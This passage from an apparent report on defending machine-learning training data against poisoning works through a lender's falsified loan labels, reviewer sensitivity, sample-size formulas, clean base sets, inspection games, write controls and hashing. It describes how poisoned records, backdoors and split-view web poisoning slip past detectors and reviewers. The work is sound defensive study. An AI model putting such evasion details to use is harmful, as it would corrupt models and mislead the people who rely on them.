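The reviewer needs the record, its source documents and a written definition of each label. For loans, the definition must cover cases such as a borrower who stopped paying and later settled for half the balance, or reviewers will disagree about unpoisoned records. The reviewer should not know whether the record came from a random draw or a detector's list, because reviewers are more likely to suspect a record if they know software flagged it and to trust it if they know it wasn't flagged.

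Hiding the recorded outcome is better still. The reviewer reads the ledger and enters "repaid" or "defaulted", and a program compares the entry with the training record. The reviewer is then looking for defaults, which are about one in ten records, rather than poisoned records, which are one in 2,000 across the whole set, and so has less reason to expect to find nothing. Hiding the outcome also makes it harder to approve a record without opening the ledger. Test records, in this case loans with confirmed defaults, are still useful because they reveal anyone who enters "repaid" out of habit. If lapses of attention cause many misses, short sessions should help too.

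Then the lender has to decide how many people read each record. If two reviewers work independently and a flag from either one counts, the pair's sensitivity is

1 − (1 − s)².

With the 0.92 from the image study, the formula gives more than 0.99. For the content-only attacks, the pair would still catch only about a quarter of the poison, and false alarms would rise from 9% to 17%. These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes that the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, and a record that looks ordinary to one will probably look ordinary to the other. Becker and colleagues describe one study in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect in visual search and another in which it didn't.

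Double reading is also a poor way to find rare poison when most of the data will go unread. Two people who read the same n records find n × p × s × (2 − s) poisoned ones on average, but if they read different records they find 2 × n × p × s, which is always more. At a sensitivity (s) of 0.92, splitting the work finds 85% more. The lender should therefore assign most records in the sample to one reader each and save second readings for records where a mistake would be serious, namely those that someone has flagged and those that will go into a clean base set. A second reading of perhaps one ordinary record in 20 would show how often reviewers disagree.

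When two reviewers disagree about a record, a third person decides. *FORGE* (2026) used this arrangement to judge whether poisoned sources had influenced claims in AI-written research, with two people labelling each claim independently. The third person should see more evidence than the first two, such as the complete loan file, and needs at least four verdicts to choose from: sound, honest error, suspected tampering and undecidable. Without "undecidable", unclear records end up marked as sound.

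One wrong label rarely shows whether someone altered it on purpose, but several together may. Suppose staff enter 1% of outcomes wrongly at random. Among 600 loans from the affected source, that would produce about six honest errors. Nine loans in ten are repaid, so most of these errors would be repaid loans recorded as defaults, and on average fewer than one would be a default recorded as repaid. The attack adds about 15 defaults recorded as repaid, all among self-employed borrowers. An adjudicator who judged each case separately could attribute every one to carelessness.

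For this reason the lender should log every review, including those that found nothing wrong. A useful entry gives the record and the version of the data it came from, how the lender selected it, who reviewed it and when, which document they opened, what they found there, and the final verdict. With the entries in one table, the lender can count errors by source, group and direction, and recalculate s for each reviewer. If a reviewer missed most of the test records, the lender can use the log to find the records that reviewer approved and have them checked again.

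### Clean base sets

Reviewed records can also improve the automated checks. To learn what normal data looks like, many detectors need a clean base set, which is a small collection of records known to be free of poison. Zeng and colleagues tested five defences that rely on such a set, first with a clean one and then with a few poisoned records mixed in.

| Defence | Poison in the base set | Measure | Pure set | Contaminated set |
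|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, which looks for traces of triggers in images | 1 of 100 | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD, which judges whether a model has a backdoor | 10 of 1,000 | Ranking score, where guessing gives 50% | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse, which removes backdoors | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success afterwards | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| I-BAU, which also removes backdoors | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success afterwards | 12.58% | 81.82% |
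| MW-Net, which trains despite false labels | 20 of 100 | Model accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% |

A single poisoned image made the frequency detector useless. MW-Net was much less sensitive, and with a fifth of its base set mislabelled it was still more accurate than a model with no defence, at 69.99%. The required purity therefore depends on the defence, and defenders should find out how sensitive theirs is before relying on it.

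Human screening may not reach that purity. With f for the false alarm rate, the share of poison among the records that a reviewer approves is

p × (1 − s) / (p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × (1 − f)).

For the label attack in the image study, where p was 10%, this comes to about 1%. A base set of 100 approved images would contain one poisoned image on average and have about a 36% chance of containing none. For the content-only attacks, the share would fall only from 10% to about 9.5%.

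A low poison rate makes it much easier to build a clean base set. If the lender draws 100 records at random from its million, there is a 95% chance that none is poisoned, even before anyone reads them. If it draws all 100 from the affected source, that chance falls to 8%. The lender should therefore build its base set from many sources and have two people check every record against its source document, which is practical for a few hundred records.

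Zeng and colleagues also developed Meta-Sift, an automated method for selecting a base set. It looks for a split of the data where a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. A model trained only on clean records should fit poisoned ones poorly, so the clean records should collect in the training part. Trying every split is impossible, so the method learns a weight for each record. It averages the weights from several training runs and keeps the highest-weighted records in each class.

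In every test on photographs, traffic signs and faces where fewer than half the images were poisoned, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned. When half the images were poisoned, the selected sets contained 24% to 63% as much poison as a random selection. The method finds records that a clean model predicts badly, so on loans it would probably reject some genuine but unexpected defaults and keep many of the false "repaid" labels.

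### Starting from confirmed poison

A careful review may also confirm that some records are poisoned, and most detectors that use a base set ignore these. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use both kinds. In their main experiments on CIFAR-10, they started from only 22 verified images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different image collection turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that the method can measure how similar any two pictures are. Each unverified image x then gets the score

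score(x) = Σ g(j) × e^(τ × sim(x, j)) / Σ e^(τ × sim(x, j)).

Both sums run over the verified images j. The value g(j) is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, sim is the similarity between the two images, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. The score is the share of verified images that are poisoned, with the most similar images weighted most heavily. The method removes every image that scores 0.5 or more.

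The researchers tested three clean-label attacks that aim to make the model misclassify one chosen image. Each used 500 poisoned images among 50,000. SAGE found at least 480 of them on average in every setting and removed 769 to 995 images in total, of which about a third to a half were clean. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials, compared with 15% to 100% without a defence. A rival method also reduced one attack's success rate to 5% but discarded about 20,000 images.

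SAGE's results were weaker in other tests. On a collection with 200 classes, it found only about half the poison, although the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. Four clean-label backdoors succeeded about 90% of the time or more without a defence, and between 13% and 46% of the time after SAGE. SAGE wrongly removed about 200 clean images when it was given the same number of clean examples from each class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when those examples were drawn at random.

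Obtaining the two poisoned examples is the difficult part. At a poison rate of 1%, a perfect inspector would have to examine about 200 random images to find two. Labellers with the sensitivity of 0.14 reported for this kind of attack would have to examine about 1,400, and would also flag about 130 clean images. Han and colleagues assume that a forensic expert makes no such mistakes, and they did not test what happens if a verified example is wrong. They also point out that an attacker could make the poisoned records less alike, though this would weaken the attack somewhat.

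SAGE is therefore more useful for finding the rest of an attack than for discovering that there is one. If investigators have already confirmed a few poisoned images, the method can search the remaining 50,000 in about four minutes. The researchers tested it only on images, and like the activation-based methods, it probably would not distinguish the lender's falsely labelled loans from honest loans to similar people. The lender's verified loans are more useful as a reference for the default rate in each group and, once removed from the training data, as sentinel inputs.

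## How many records to sample, and from where

Once the lender has estimated reviewer sensitivity and chosen a number of poisoned records to plan for, it can calculate how many records its reviewers need to read. The required sample size depends heavily on where the records come from.

### The chance of a correct flag

One random draw produces a correct flag with probability p × s, the poison rate times reviewer sensitivity, and fails to do so with probability 1 − p × s. The chance that n draws all fail is (1 − p × s)^n, so the chance of at least one correct flag is

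1 − (1 − p × s)^n.

Suppose the lender reads 300 records from the whole million, where p is 0.05%. Because 86% of such samples contain no poison, even perfect reviewers have only a 14% chance of raising a correct flag.

Setting the formula equal to 0.95 and solving for n gives the sample needed for a 95% chance:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × s).

Food inspectors use the same calculation with s equal to 1. The US meat and poultry inspectorate's table, *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (FSIS, 2020), gives 2,995 samples for a 95% chance of detecting a violation that affects 0.1% of the population. The lender needs twice as many samples because its poison rate is half that.

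| Where the lender samples | Poison rate | s = 1 | s = 0.9 | s = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set | 0.05% | 5,990 | 6,656 | 42,795 |
| Affected source | 2.5% | 119 | 132 | 855 |
| Self-employed borrowers at that source | 5% | 59 | 66 | 427 |

The professional labellers in the image study had a sensitivity close to 0.9 for false labels and slightly below 0.14 for altered pixels.

In *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, Aslam, Popa and Rivest work out how many precincts to recount after an election. They describe a shortcut called the rule of three, which is to take a sample large enough to contain three bad items on average. Such a sample has about a 1 in 20 chance of containing none, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If reviewers miss some bad records, the sample should be large enough for three correct flags on average, so n is about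 3 / (p × s). An average of one correct flag isn't enough, because about 37% of such samples would produce none.

The last column of the table is probably too optimistic because it assumes that reviewers have an independent 14% chance of noticing each poisoned record. If an attacker uses the same technique throughout, reviewers may recognise it nearly every time or never. If they never do, reading 43,000 records is no better than reading 400. The lender's value of s is also uncertain. When reviewers flag 45 of 50 test records, the true sensitivity could be as low as 0.79, and planning for that raises the sample to about 7,600.

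The formula treats the draws as independent, as if the same record could come up twice. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without repeats. The chance that a sample contains exactly y of the k poisoned records is

C(k, y) × C(N − k, n − y) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying this by (1 − s)^y, the chance that reviewers miss all y, and adding up the results for every possible y gives the chance of no correct flag. For perfect reviewers, Aslam and colleagues found a much simpler formula that is almost exact. In the notation used here, it is

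n = (N − (k − 1) / 2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/k)).

For the lender's whole set, this gives 5,973 records instead of 5,990, a negligible saving. The saving matters when the sample is a large part of the set. With ten bad precincts among 400, the rule of three gives 120 recounts, but 103 are enough.

For a given poison rate, the sample size needed hardly depends on N once the set is large. A rule such as "review 1% of everything" therefore protects large sets much better than small ones. At the affected source, reviewers would check 200 records and have a 99% chance of including at least one poisoned record. In a group of 1,000 loans with the 5% poison rate in the table, they would check ten records and have a 40% chance.

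### What a sample with no finds proves

If perfect reviewers read 5,990 random records and find nothing, the lender can say that a review like this would have found at least one poisoned record 95% of the time if the set held 500 or more. The chance that the set is clean isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely an attack was before the review.

The rule of three also works in reverse. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, explains that if none of n patients had a particular adverse effect, the upper 95% limit on its true rate is 3/n. For poisoned records the limit is

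p ≤ 3 / (n × s).

A clean sample of 200 is consistent with a poison rate of up to 1.5%, or 15,000 records in the lender's million, even with perfect reviewers. A clean sample of 6,000 lowers the limit to 500 records if s is 1, but only to about 3,600 if s is 0.14. If s is zero, there is no limit. A sample with no finds therefore limits only the amount of poison that reviewers could recognise.

Inspectors in other fields face the same limit. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), an international standard for finding pests in plant shipments, warns that inspectors should not generally assume they detect every infested item they examine, and that a shipment can contain pests even if none are allowed in the sample. Veterinary scientists have the same difficulty showing that a herd is free of disease. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches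 for substantiating freedom from infection*, absolute proof would require testing every animal with a perfect test.

### False alarms and the second check

Reviewers flag clean records too. With f for the false alarm rate, the average number of flags is

n × (p × s + (1 − p) × f),

which is how *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* combines true and false positives in disease surveys. The labellers in the image study flagged 9.13% of clean images. At that rate, a sample of 6,000 loans would produce about 550 false flags, beside some three poisoned records. A perfectly clean set would produce about 550 flags as well, so the lender can't treat flags alone as evidence of poison.

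Some disease surveys deal with this by counting positive tests. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method in which investigators conclude that a disease is rarer than a chosen level if the number of positives doesn't exceed a set cut-off. The method needs large samples. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* considers a test that detects 94% of infections and wrongly flags 4% of healthy people. To be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of people are infected, investigators who survey 500 people can allow at most 15 positives. But 500 healthy people would produce 20 false positives on average, so a region with no infections would pass only 15% of the time. With 7,500 people, it would pass 93% of the time.

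The lender can't reliably detect the poison by counting flags. In a sample of 6,000 loans, chance moves the number of false flags up or down by about 22, which hides the two or three extra flags from poisoned records. To detect 500 poisoned records reliably from the count, the lender would have to read about five million loans, five times as many as it has.

It therefore needs a second check that compares each flagged record with its source document to decide whether the flag is correct. This works well if reviewers can recognise the poison by eye. At 30 seconds per visual check and five minutes per ledger check, reading 6,000 records takes 50 hours and checking 550 flags takes another 46. Checking all 6,000 against the ledger would take 500 hours. The two sensitivities multiply, so a visual check at 0.92 followed by a ledger check at 0.95 has a combined sensitivity of 0.87, and the sample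 should grow to about 6,900 to compensate.

A false "repaid" label looks correct to a reviewer, though. If reviewers flag these records no more often than clean ones, they send only about 9% of the poisoned records to the second check, and the two checks together have a 23% chance of finding any. The lender has to check the ledger first to catch this attack. At a sensitivity of 0.95, that takes about 6,300 ledger checks, or 525 hours of work.

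### Why random reading fails on a web-scale corpus

An earlier note by one of the same election researchers, Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, gives another estimate of the sample needed for a 95% chance with perfect checking:

n = N × (1 − e^(−3/k)).

If k stays fixed, the required sample grows in proportion to N. With k at 250, the number of poisoned records that worked in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the expression in brackets is about 0.012. Someone would have to read about 1.2% of the corpus, however large it was.

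The largest corpus in those experiments held 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. Reading 1.2% of them would mean reading 3.1 million documents, which at one minute each would take one person about 30 years of full-time work. A more manageable sample of 6,000 documents would have a 0.6% chance of containing at least one poisoned document. For the smallest model's standard corpus of 12 billion tokens, the number to read would be about 143,000. The work of random reading therefore grows with the amount of training text, while the attacker's effort stays about the same.

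Random sampling works almost as poorly for image collections. Finding at least one of 1,000 replaced images among 400 million would take a random sample of about 1.2 million.

Human reading is practical only when something else has narrowed down which records to read. If all 250 poisoned documents came from one website with 5,000 pages, a random sample of 59 pages from that site would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. But a web corpus can contain millions of sites, so a developer could sample only a few of them this heavily, such as sites that are new to the corpus or have recently changed owners.

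### Sampling by source and by group

Sampling 119 records from the affected source gives the same chance of finding a poisoned record as sampling 5,990 from the whole dataset. *Use of trachea-bronchial swab qPCR testing to confirm Mycoplasma hyopneumoniae seropositivity* describes a similar plan. Veterinarians wanted to know whether a farm with 6,000 pigs had a lung infection. They assumed that 2.5% of the animals would carry it and used a test with a sensitivity of 75%. They took 162 samples, 18 from each of nine age groups, which is close to the 159 given by the formula above.

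But the lender doesn't know in advance which source is affected. If it takes 119 records from each of its 40 sources, it reads 4,760, only a fifth fewer than the 6,000 it would sample from the whole set. And 119 records per source are enough only if the poison rate in the affected source is at least 2.5%. In a source with 100,000 loans, 500 false labels are only 0.5%, and 119 records have a 45% chance of including one. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of 500 poisoned records, whichever source they are in, the lender has to read about 0.6% of every source, which adds up to 6,000 again. A random sample of 6,000 from the whole set would already include about 120 records from the affected source.

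Sampling by source also gives small sources enough records to assess. A source with 2,000 loans would contribute only about 12 to a random sample of 6,000 drawn from all sources, too few to judge it by. IPPC expects that dividing a shipment into parts and sampling each one will almost always improve accuracy, especially when infestation varies between parts.

Sampling by source also makes a false label easier to interpret. Suppose again that staff enter 1% of outcomes wrongly. A random sample of 6,000 loans would then include about six defaults recorded as repaid by accident and three that the attacker changed. A sample of 119 loans from the affected source would include, on average, about three that the attacker changed and 0.1 recorded as repaid by accident. The lender should therefore group the false labels it finds by source and draw perhaps 200 more records from any source where a default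 appears as repaid. Those records would contain about five more such defaults at the affected source and usually none at an honest one.

The largest saving comes from sampling the groups where an attack would do the most harm. As calculated earlier, an attacker who edits labels has to falsify a share d − t of a group's records, the gap between its true default rate and the lender's threshold. The sample needed for a 95% chance is then about

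n = 3 / ((d − t) × s).

Group size doesn't appear in this formula, so with d at 12% and t at 7%, perfect reviewers need about 60 records whether the group has 10,000 loans or 1,000. This is useful because the statistical tests described earlier get weaker as groups shrink. A group of 200 loans with ten false labels is too small for the test on default rates to be reliable, but according to IPPC's exact table, 51 random records have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten.

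The lender can narrow the search further by sampling only loans marked "repaid". Self-employed borrowers at the affected source have 9,300 such loans, of which 500 are falsely marked, so 55 records are enough. The list produced by influence scoring is therefore a good one to sample from, even though it is useless for identifying the poisoned records. If the attacker had added invented loans instead of editing labels, about 42% of the group would be fake, and six records would probably expose the attack.

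All of this requires the lender to name the right group.

### Why part of the sample should stay random

The table compares five ways to allocate 1,200 ledger checks, or 100 hours of work, at a sensitivity of 0.95. Each figure is the chance of finding at least one of the 500 false labels. The lender has a list of ten groups that would be costly to approve wrongly, and the attacker's target may or may not be on it.

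| Where the 1,200 records come from | Target on the list | Target not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Whole set at random | 43% | 43% |
| 30 from each source | 51% | 51% |
| Isolation Forest's most unusual 1% | about 43% | about 43% |
| 120 from each listed group | 99.7% | about 0% |
| 60 from each listed group, 600 from the whole set | 96% | 25% |

Isolation Forest's list again does no better than a random draw. The fourth plan is the best if the lender has guessed correctly but useless otherwise. The last plan lowers protection for the listed groups by less than four percentage points and gives a one-in-four chance of finding an attack nobody thought of. It is a sensible default, and the lender can increase the random part if it has little confidence in its list.

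The random part also lets the lender estimate how much poison the set contains. The lender can learn little about the rest of the set from records chosen because they look suspicious. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) reject automatic error detectors for choosing a sample because the estimated error rate could be biased. The IPPC accepts targeted samples if the only aim is to find a pest, but does not allow conclusions about the whole shipment to be drawn from them.

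For years, the US tax authority, the IRS, has audited some returns because they look suspicious and separately audited a random sample of about 15,000 a year to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. It uses the random audits, not the targeted ones, to train the model that picks suspicious returns. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used past audits to test whether one sample could serve both purposes. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment collected a lot of money but gave substantially biased estimates. Adding even a small random share greatly reduced the bias.

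Their own method gives every return some chance of selection and riskier returns a higher one, then corrects for the difference. This correction, called Horvitz-Thompson weighting, divides each find by that record's chance of selection. Suppose 100,000 of the lender's loans are new since the last training round and 900,000 are older. If the lender samples 4,000 new loans and 2,000 older ones, a new loan has a 4% chance of selection and an older one about 0.22%. Each poisoned record found therefore counts as 25 if it is a new loan and 450 if it is an older one. If perfect reviewers find two among the new loans and none among the older ones, the estimate is 50 poisoned records, whereas applying the unweighted rate of 2 in 6,000 to all the loans would give 333.

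The corrected estimate is right on average but can vary a lot from sample to sample, because finding one poisoned record among the older loans would add 450 to it. Henderson and colleagues report the same drawback for their method. The lender is also less likely to find poisoned records in the data it samples less. If all 500 poisoned records were among the older loans, this sample would have a 67% chance of including at least one, compared with 95% for 6,000 records drawn evenly. Sampling new data more heavily is therefore reasonable only if someone reviewed the older data properly when it arrived.

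Text records need another kind of weighting, because a long document can carry more poison than a short one. Election auditors have a similar problem with precincts. Aslam, Popa and Rivest warn in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes* that methods designed for equal precincts can waste effort or lose statistical confidence when sizes vary. A developer could make a document's chance of selection proportional to its length, or divide long documents into pieces of equal size and sample those.

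### What quality inspection assumes

Manufacturers have long used acceptance sampling to decide whether to accept a delivery. An inspector examines n items and accepts the delivery only if no more than c are defective. The main international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), applies to a series of deliveries from one producer using one process. A buyer with several producers has to treat each one separately, which supports sampling by source. The standard also covers records and administrative procedures, so a lender could reasonably consider using it for training data.

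Klie and colleagues adapted acceptance sampling to labelled datasets. In one of their plans, the inspector checks 428 records from a batch of 1,000 and accepts the batch if no more than eight are wrong. The inspector should nearly always accept a batch with 1% errors, and should accept one with 3% errors at most 10% of the time. Plans that let the inspector stop early reduced the number of checks by up to half compared with estimating the error rate directly.

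These plans control ordinary mistakes well but are risky against an attacker, first because they tolerate some errors. ISO bases its plans on an acceptance quality limit, the highest average percentage of defects the buyer will accept. A few accidental errors do little harm to a model, but the same number of false labels in one group may change its decisions. If a batch of 1,000 records from the affected source contained 25 false labels and no other errors, the plan that samples 428 records would still accept it nearly one time in five. The inspector could find eight loans falsely marked "repaid" and still approve the batch.

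ISO's switching rules also allow a producer with consistently good results to move to smaller samples, and the 2026 edition adds procedures for skipping some deliveries. An honest producer's past quality is a fair guide to its future quality, but an attacker can send clean data until inspection is reduced. Suppose the lender cuts its sample from 119 records to 40 after several clean deliveries. Its chance of drawing a poisoned record from the affected source falls from 95% to 64%. If it also skips half the deliveries at random, the chance falls to 32%.

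The third assumption is that a reviewer's error rate stays the same. An attacker can choose whichever alteration reviewers are worst at recognising, whereas factory defects aren't chosen to evade the inspector. The lender should therefore use the value of s for the attack it wants to find that is hardest to recognise, not an average over all kinds of attack.

Random selection doesn't depend on honest suppliers. The probability in the formula comes from the lender's own draw, so it holds wherever the attacker put the poison, as long as the attacker can't predict the draw.

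Discovery sampling, a method from auditing, suits this purpose better. Auditors use it when they expect a problem, such as fraudulent transactions, to be very rare and want to know whether there is at least one case, as AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition* explains. This is the calculation at the start of the section. One confirmed case leads to an investigation, whatever the total. The drawback is that reviewers can no longer stop early on a clean set and have to finish the whole sample before the lender can accept the data. If they find a case, the lender also can't replace the sample with a new one. IPPC calls it unacceptable to repeat a correctly drawn sample in the hope of a different result.

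### Making the selection unpredictable

If a supplier knows that the lender always reads the first 200 records of a delivery, or every hundredth record, it can put the poison elsewhere. The sample then contains no poisoned records, and the formula no longer applies.

Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, beginning with arms control. *Chapter 51 Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes inspection games as an extension of ordinary statistical testing to an opponent who reacts to the test. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the inspector aims first to deter violations and, only if that fails, to detect them with the highest probability and as soon as possible.

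Deterrence can take much less work than detection. Let G be what a supplier gains from a successful attack and L what it loses if someone catches it. The attack stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection exceeds

G / L.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) derives this ratio as the rate at which an inspector should inspect when inspections always detect violations. Suppose a broker could earn 50,000 by disguising bad loans but would lose a contract worth 1,000,000 if caught. A 5% chance of detection would then make the attack unprofitable, and three random ledger checks at the affected source would provide that chance.

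Sampling deters only people who know about the checks, can be identified and care about what they would lose if caught. A broker under contract may meet these conditions. An anonymous person who plants text on public web pages loses almost nothing if a developer discovers it, so no amount of sampling will deter them. A bribed employee is somewhere in between. The lender should therefore treat deterrence as an extra benefit with known suppliers and choose its sample size for detection.

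It helps if the lender announces the inspection rate but keeps the selection secret. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) shows that in the basic game, where neither side can commit to a plan in advance, both act at random, so some violations always occur. But according to *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), if the inspector can commit to a random plan in advance, the other side obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain.

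Police at Los Angeles airport adopted random schedules because attackers may watch a target for 18 to 36 months to learn its routines, according to an official in Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008). A supplier that has delivered data for years has had as much time to learn the lender's habits. The simplest precaution is to draw the sample only after the delivery is final, using a random number generator. Reviewers who pick records by hand can favour some kinds without noticing.

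Insiders are a greater risk. Someone who sees the list of selected records can correct those few before the review, and someone who controls the draw can leave out the poisoned ones. Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms* (2012) describes a procedure for airport searches that would help with the second problem. The authority commits to a secret number by publishing a sealed version that it can't change later. Officials then roll dice in public, and the sum of the two numbers determines who gets searched. Nobody outside can predict the selection, and when the day is over the authority reveals its secret number so that anyone can check that it followed the procedure. The lender could do the same for each delivery, with its auditors watching the dice roll.

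### Sampling at every retraining

Most lenders retrain their models regularly, so they can spread the reading over several rounds. If the poison stays in the data and the lender draws n new records in each of r rounds, the chance of at least one correct flag by the end is

1 − (1 − p × s)^(n × r).

With 500 ledger checks a month, the chance of finding the 500 false labels is 21% in any given month. After a year it reaches 94%, about the same as for 6,000 checks at once, if misses are random. But on average the lender would not discover the attack until the fifth month, and it would be approving loans with a poisoned model until then. Spreading the checks over a year is reasonable for data that has been in use for years, but a lender should finish reviewing a new source before training on it.

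Sampling is unexpectedly effective against the slow attack described earlier, in which each delivery brings only 100 more false labels. If each delivery has 20,000 records and the lender checks 119 of them against the ledger, it has a 43% chance of finding at least one false label in that delivery. After five deliveries the attacker has planted 500 false labels, and the chance that the lender has found at least one is 94%, practically the same as if all 500 had arrived together. The chance depends on how many poisoned records reviewers read in total, so the attacker gains very little by spreading the false labels over several deliveries.

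A clean result covers only the version of the data that the sample came from. Records that arrive or change afterwards need their own sample, and the lender can't apply last year's 95% to them.

The lender should also avoid a fixed yearly number of inspections that suppliers can count. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, an inspector spreads a limited number of visits over a larger number of periods, and the other side knows how many are left. If a lender allows four full audits of a broker each year and uses the last one in August, the broker knows it won't face another until January. Giving every delivery the same independent chance of a full audit, say one in three, costs the same on average, and a supplier can never be sure that a delivery will escape an audit.

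## Controlling changes to the data and acting on a find

Statistical tests and human review both depend on a poisoned record looking wrong in some way. A lender can also control who changes its data and keep a history of every change, and these controls work even when the poisoned records look ordinary. If someone finds one false label, the history may lead them to the other 499.

The main official guidance is *AI Data Security*, a May 2025 sheet from the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their partners. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, so a lender can use it as a benchmark but isn't obliged to follow it. An article on the trade news site ExecutiveGov promoting a February 2027 defence conference still cites the sheet and mentions no newer edition.

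### Who can change a record

Suppose the affected source is one of the lender's own branches. Its staff enter loan outcomes in a shared system and correct any mistakes they find, and the lender copies the outcomes into its training data once a month.

The lender should first limit write access to named people. *Data Poisoning* recommends listing every human and automated account that can write to the training data, giving each a documented owner, and reviewing the list every quarter. OWASP also recommends separate storage areas for incoming data, data preparation and training, because many engineers need to read the data but not change it. These measures prevent tampering through shared passwords, forgotten contractor accounts and staff who have no reason to edit the data, but they don't stop someone whose job includes correcting outcomes.

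Two-person approval can stop that person, unless they have an accomplice or a careless colleague. *Data Poisoning* proposes that nobody should be able both to add training data and to approve a training run. But whoever approves a run is approving a million rows at once and would probably miss 500 changed labels. The lender would do better to require approval for each change from "defaulted" to "repaid", and to have the approver check the payment ledger first, because an approver who looks only at the loan record will accept a plausible false label, just as a reviewer would. If the branch makes 20 honest changes like this a month and each takes five minutes to approve, the work takes less than two hours a month.

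Outside suppliers change their data before the lender receives it, so neither control covers those changes. *Data Poisoning* recommends keeping suppliers' deliveries in a holding area until they pass validation. The NSA and its partners also suggest asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised records. A supplier who has never checked could honestly sign that, so the certificate is useful mainly if it also describes the checks.

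### Limits on one source or contributor

A cap on each source limits the damage even if an attacker controls everything the source sends. Suppose a source supplies a share c of a group's loans and marks them all "repaid", while the rest default at the true rate d. The recorded default rate for the group can't fall below

(1 − c) × d.

For the self-employed group, d is 12% and the lender approves at 7%, so an attacker would need to control about 42% of the group's loans. A cap of 20% would keep the recorded rate at 9.6% or above. The limit is the same whether the attacker edits real loans or invents new ones.

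This cap wouldn't work in the running example, because one branch made all 10,000 of the group's loans and the lender has no other loans from that group to learn from. The lender can instead cap the number of changes each person makes. Someone limited to changing 20 loans a month from "defaulted" to "repaid" would need 25 months to change 500. A group that depends on a single source also needs more ledger checks than others.

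Both caps work only if the lender can identify contributors. A developer who collects web text can limit how much comes from each site, preferably measured in tokens. That prevents an attack through a single site, but expired domains are cheap and an attacker can buy several.

### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from data. With SHA-256, the usual standard, even a tiny change produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The lender calculates the hash of each delivery on arrival, stores it on a separate system and recalculates it before training. If the codes match, the data hasn't changed since it arrived, but this doesn't show that it was clean when it arrived.

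*Data Poisoning* overstates what the hash check can do. It warns that nobody can distinguish a poisoned dataset from a clean one without verification, which implies that verification would let them do so. In the running example, the employee alters the 500 labels before the monthly copy, so the lender hashes the false labels and the check passes before every training run. The check would detect labels altered later in the lender's own storage. It would also detect tampering in transit, provided the supplier calculates the hash before sending the data and delivers the hash separately.

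Hashing the data earlier protects it against more changes. If the payment system hashes each outcome when a loan closes, an outcome changed later at the branch will no longer match its hash. The lender should hash each record as well as the whole set, because a single hash for a million loans shows only that something changed, not which loans. A million separate hashes would take up about 32 megabytes.

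Some hashes cover the wrong data. According to Carlini and colleagues, one release of the LAION-5B image collection came with hashes of each image's web address and caption, which left the image itself unprotected. Similarly, a PDF's hash can be valid while the reviewer sees different text from what the model receives. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) studied PDFs whose displayed text differs from the text that software extracts, and found many PDF-reading programs and language-model services vulnerable. A developer should therefore also keep and hash the extracted text, and show reviewers that version.

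A hash also has no effect unless someone checks it. FaceScrub and PubFig, two older collections of face photographs, provided hashes of their images. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each collection and found that only one of the six checked the hashes.

### Versions, logs and signatures

Versioned storage keeps the old value whenever someone changes a record. The NSA and its partners recommend saving each lasting update as a new entry with a note of what changed and, where feasible, using a database that only allows additions. The lender can then compare the March and April versions and list every loan changed from default to repaid in between. An insider can still make a false change, but can no longer rely on the original value disappearing.

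A change log also records who made each change and when. To stop an insider from rewriting it unnoticed, the lender can include a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the whole log could still rebuild the chain, so the lender should send the latest hash to an outside auditor every day.

Digital signatures tie a change to a particular person. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the data and that it hasn't changed since. The agencies want organisations to sign the original data, to have each revision signed by the person who made it, and to use methods that will withstand quantum computers. With signatures in place, an administrator who edits the database directly can't pass the change off as a colleague's. But someone who steals a key can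 still produce valid signatures, and so can a dishonest employee using their own key.

### Web data that changes after indexing

Image collections that consist of web addresses are vulnerable because the picture at an address can change between indexing and download. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. If the collection includes a hash of each original image, the downloader can discard any image that has changed. The researchers added this check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests to the expired domains they had bought.

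The hash check discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Using a perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash.

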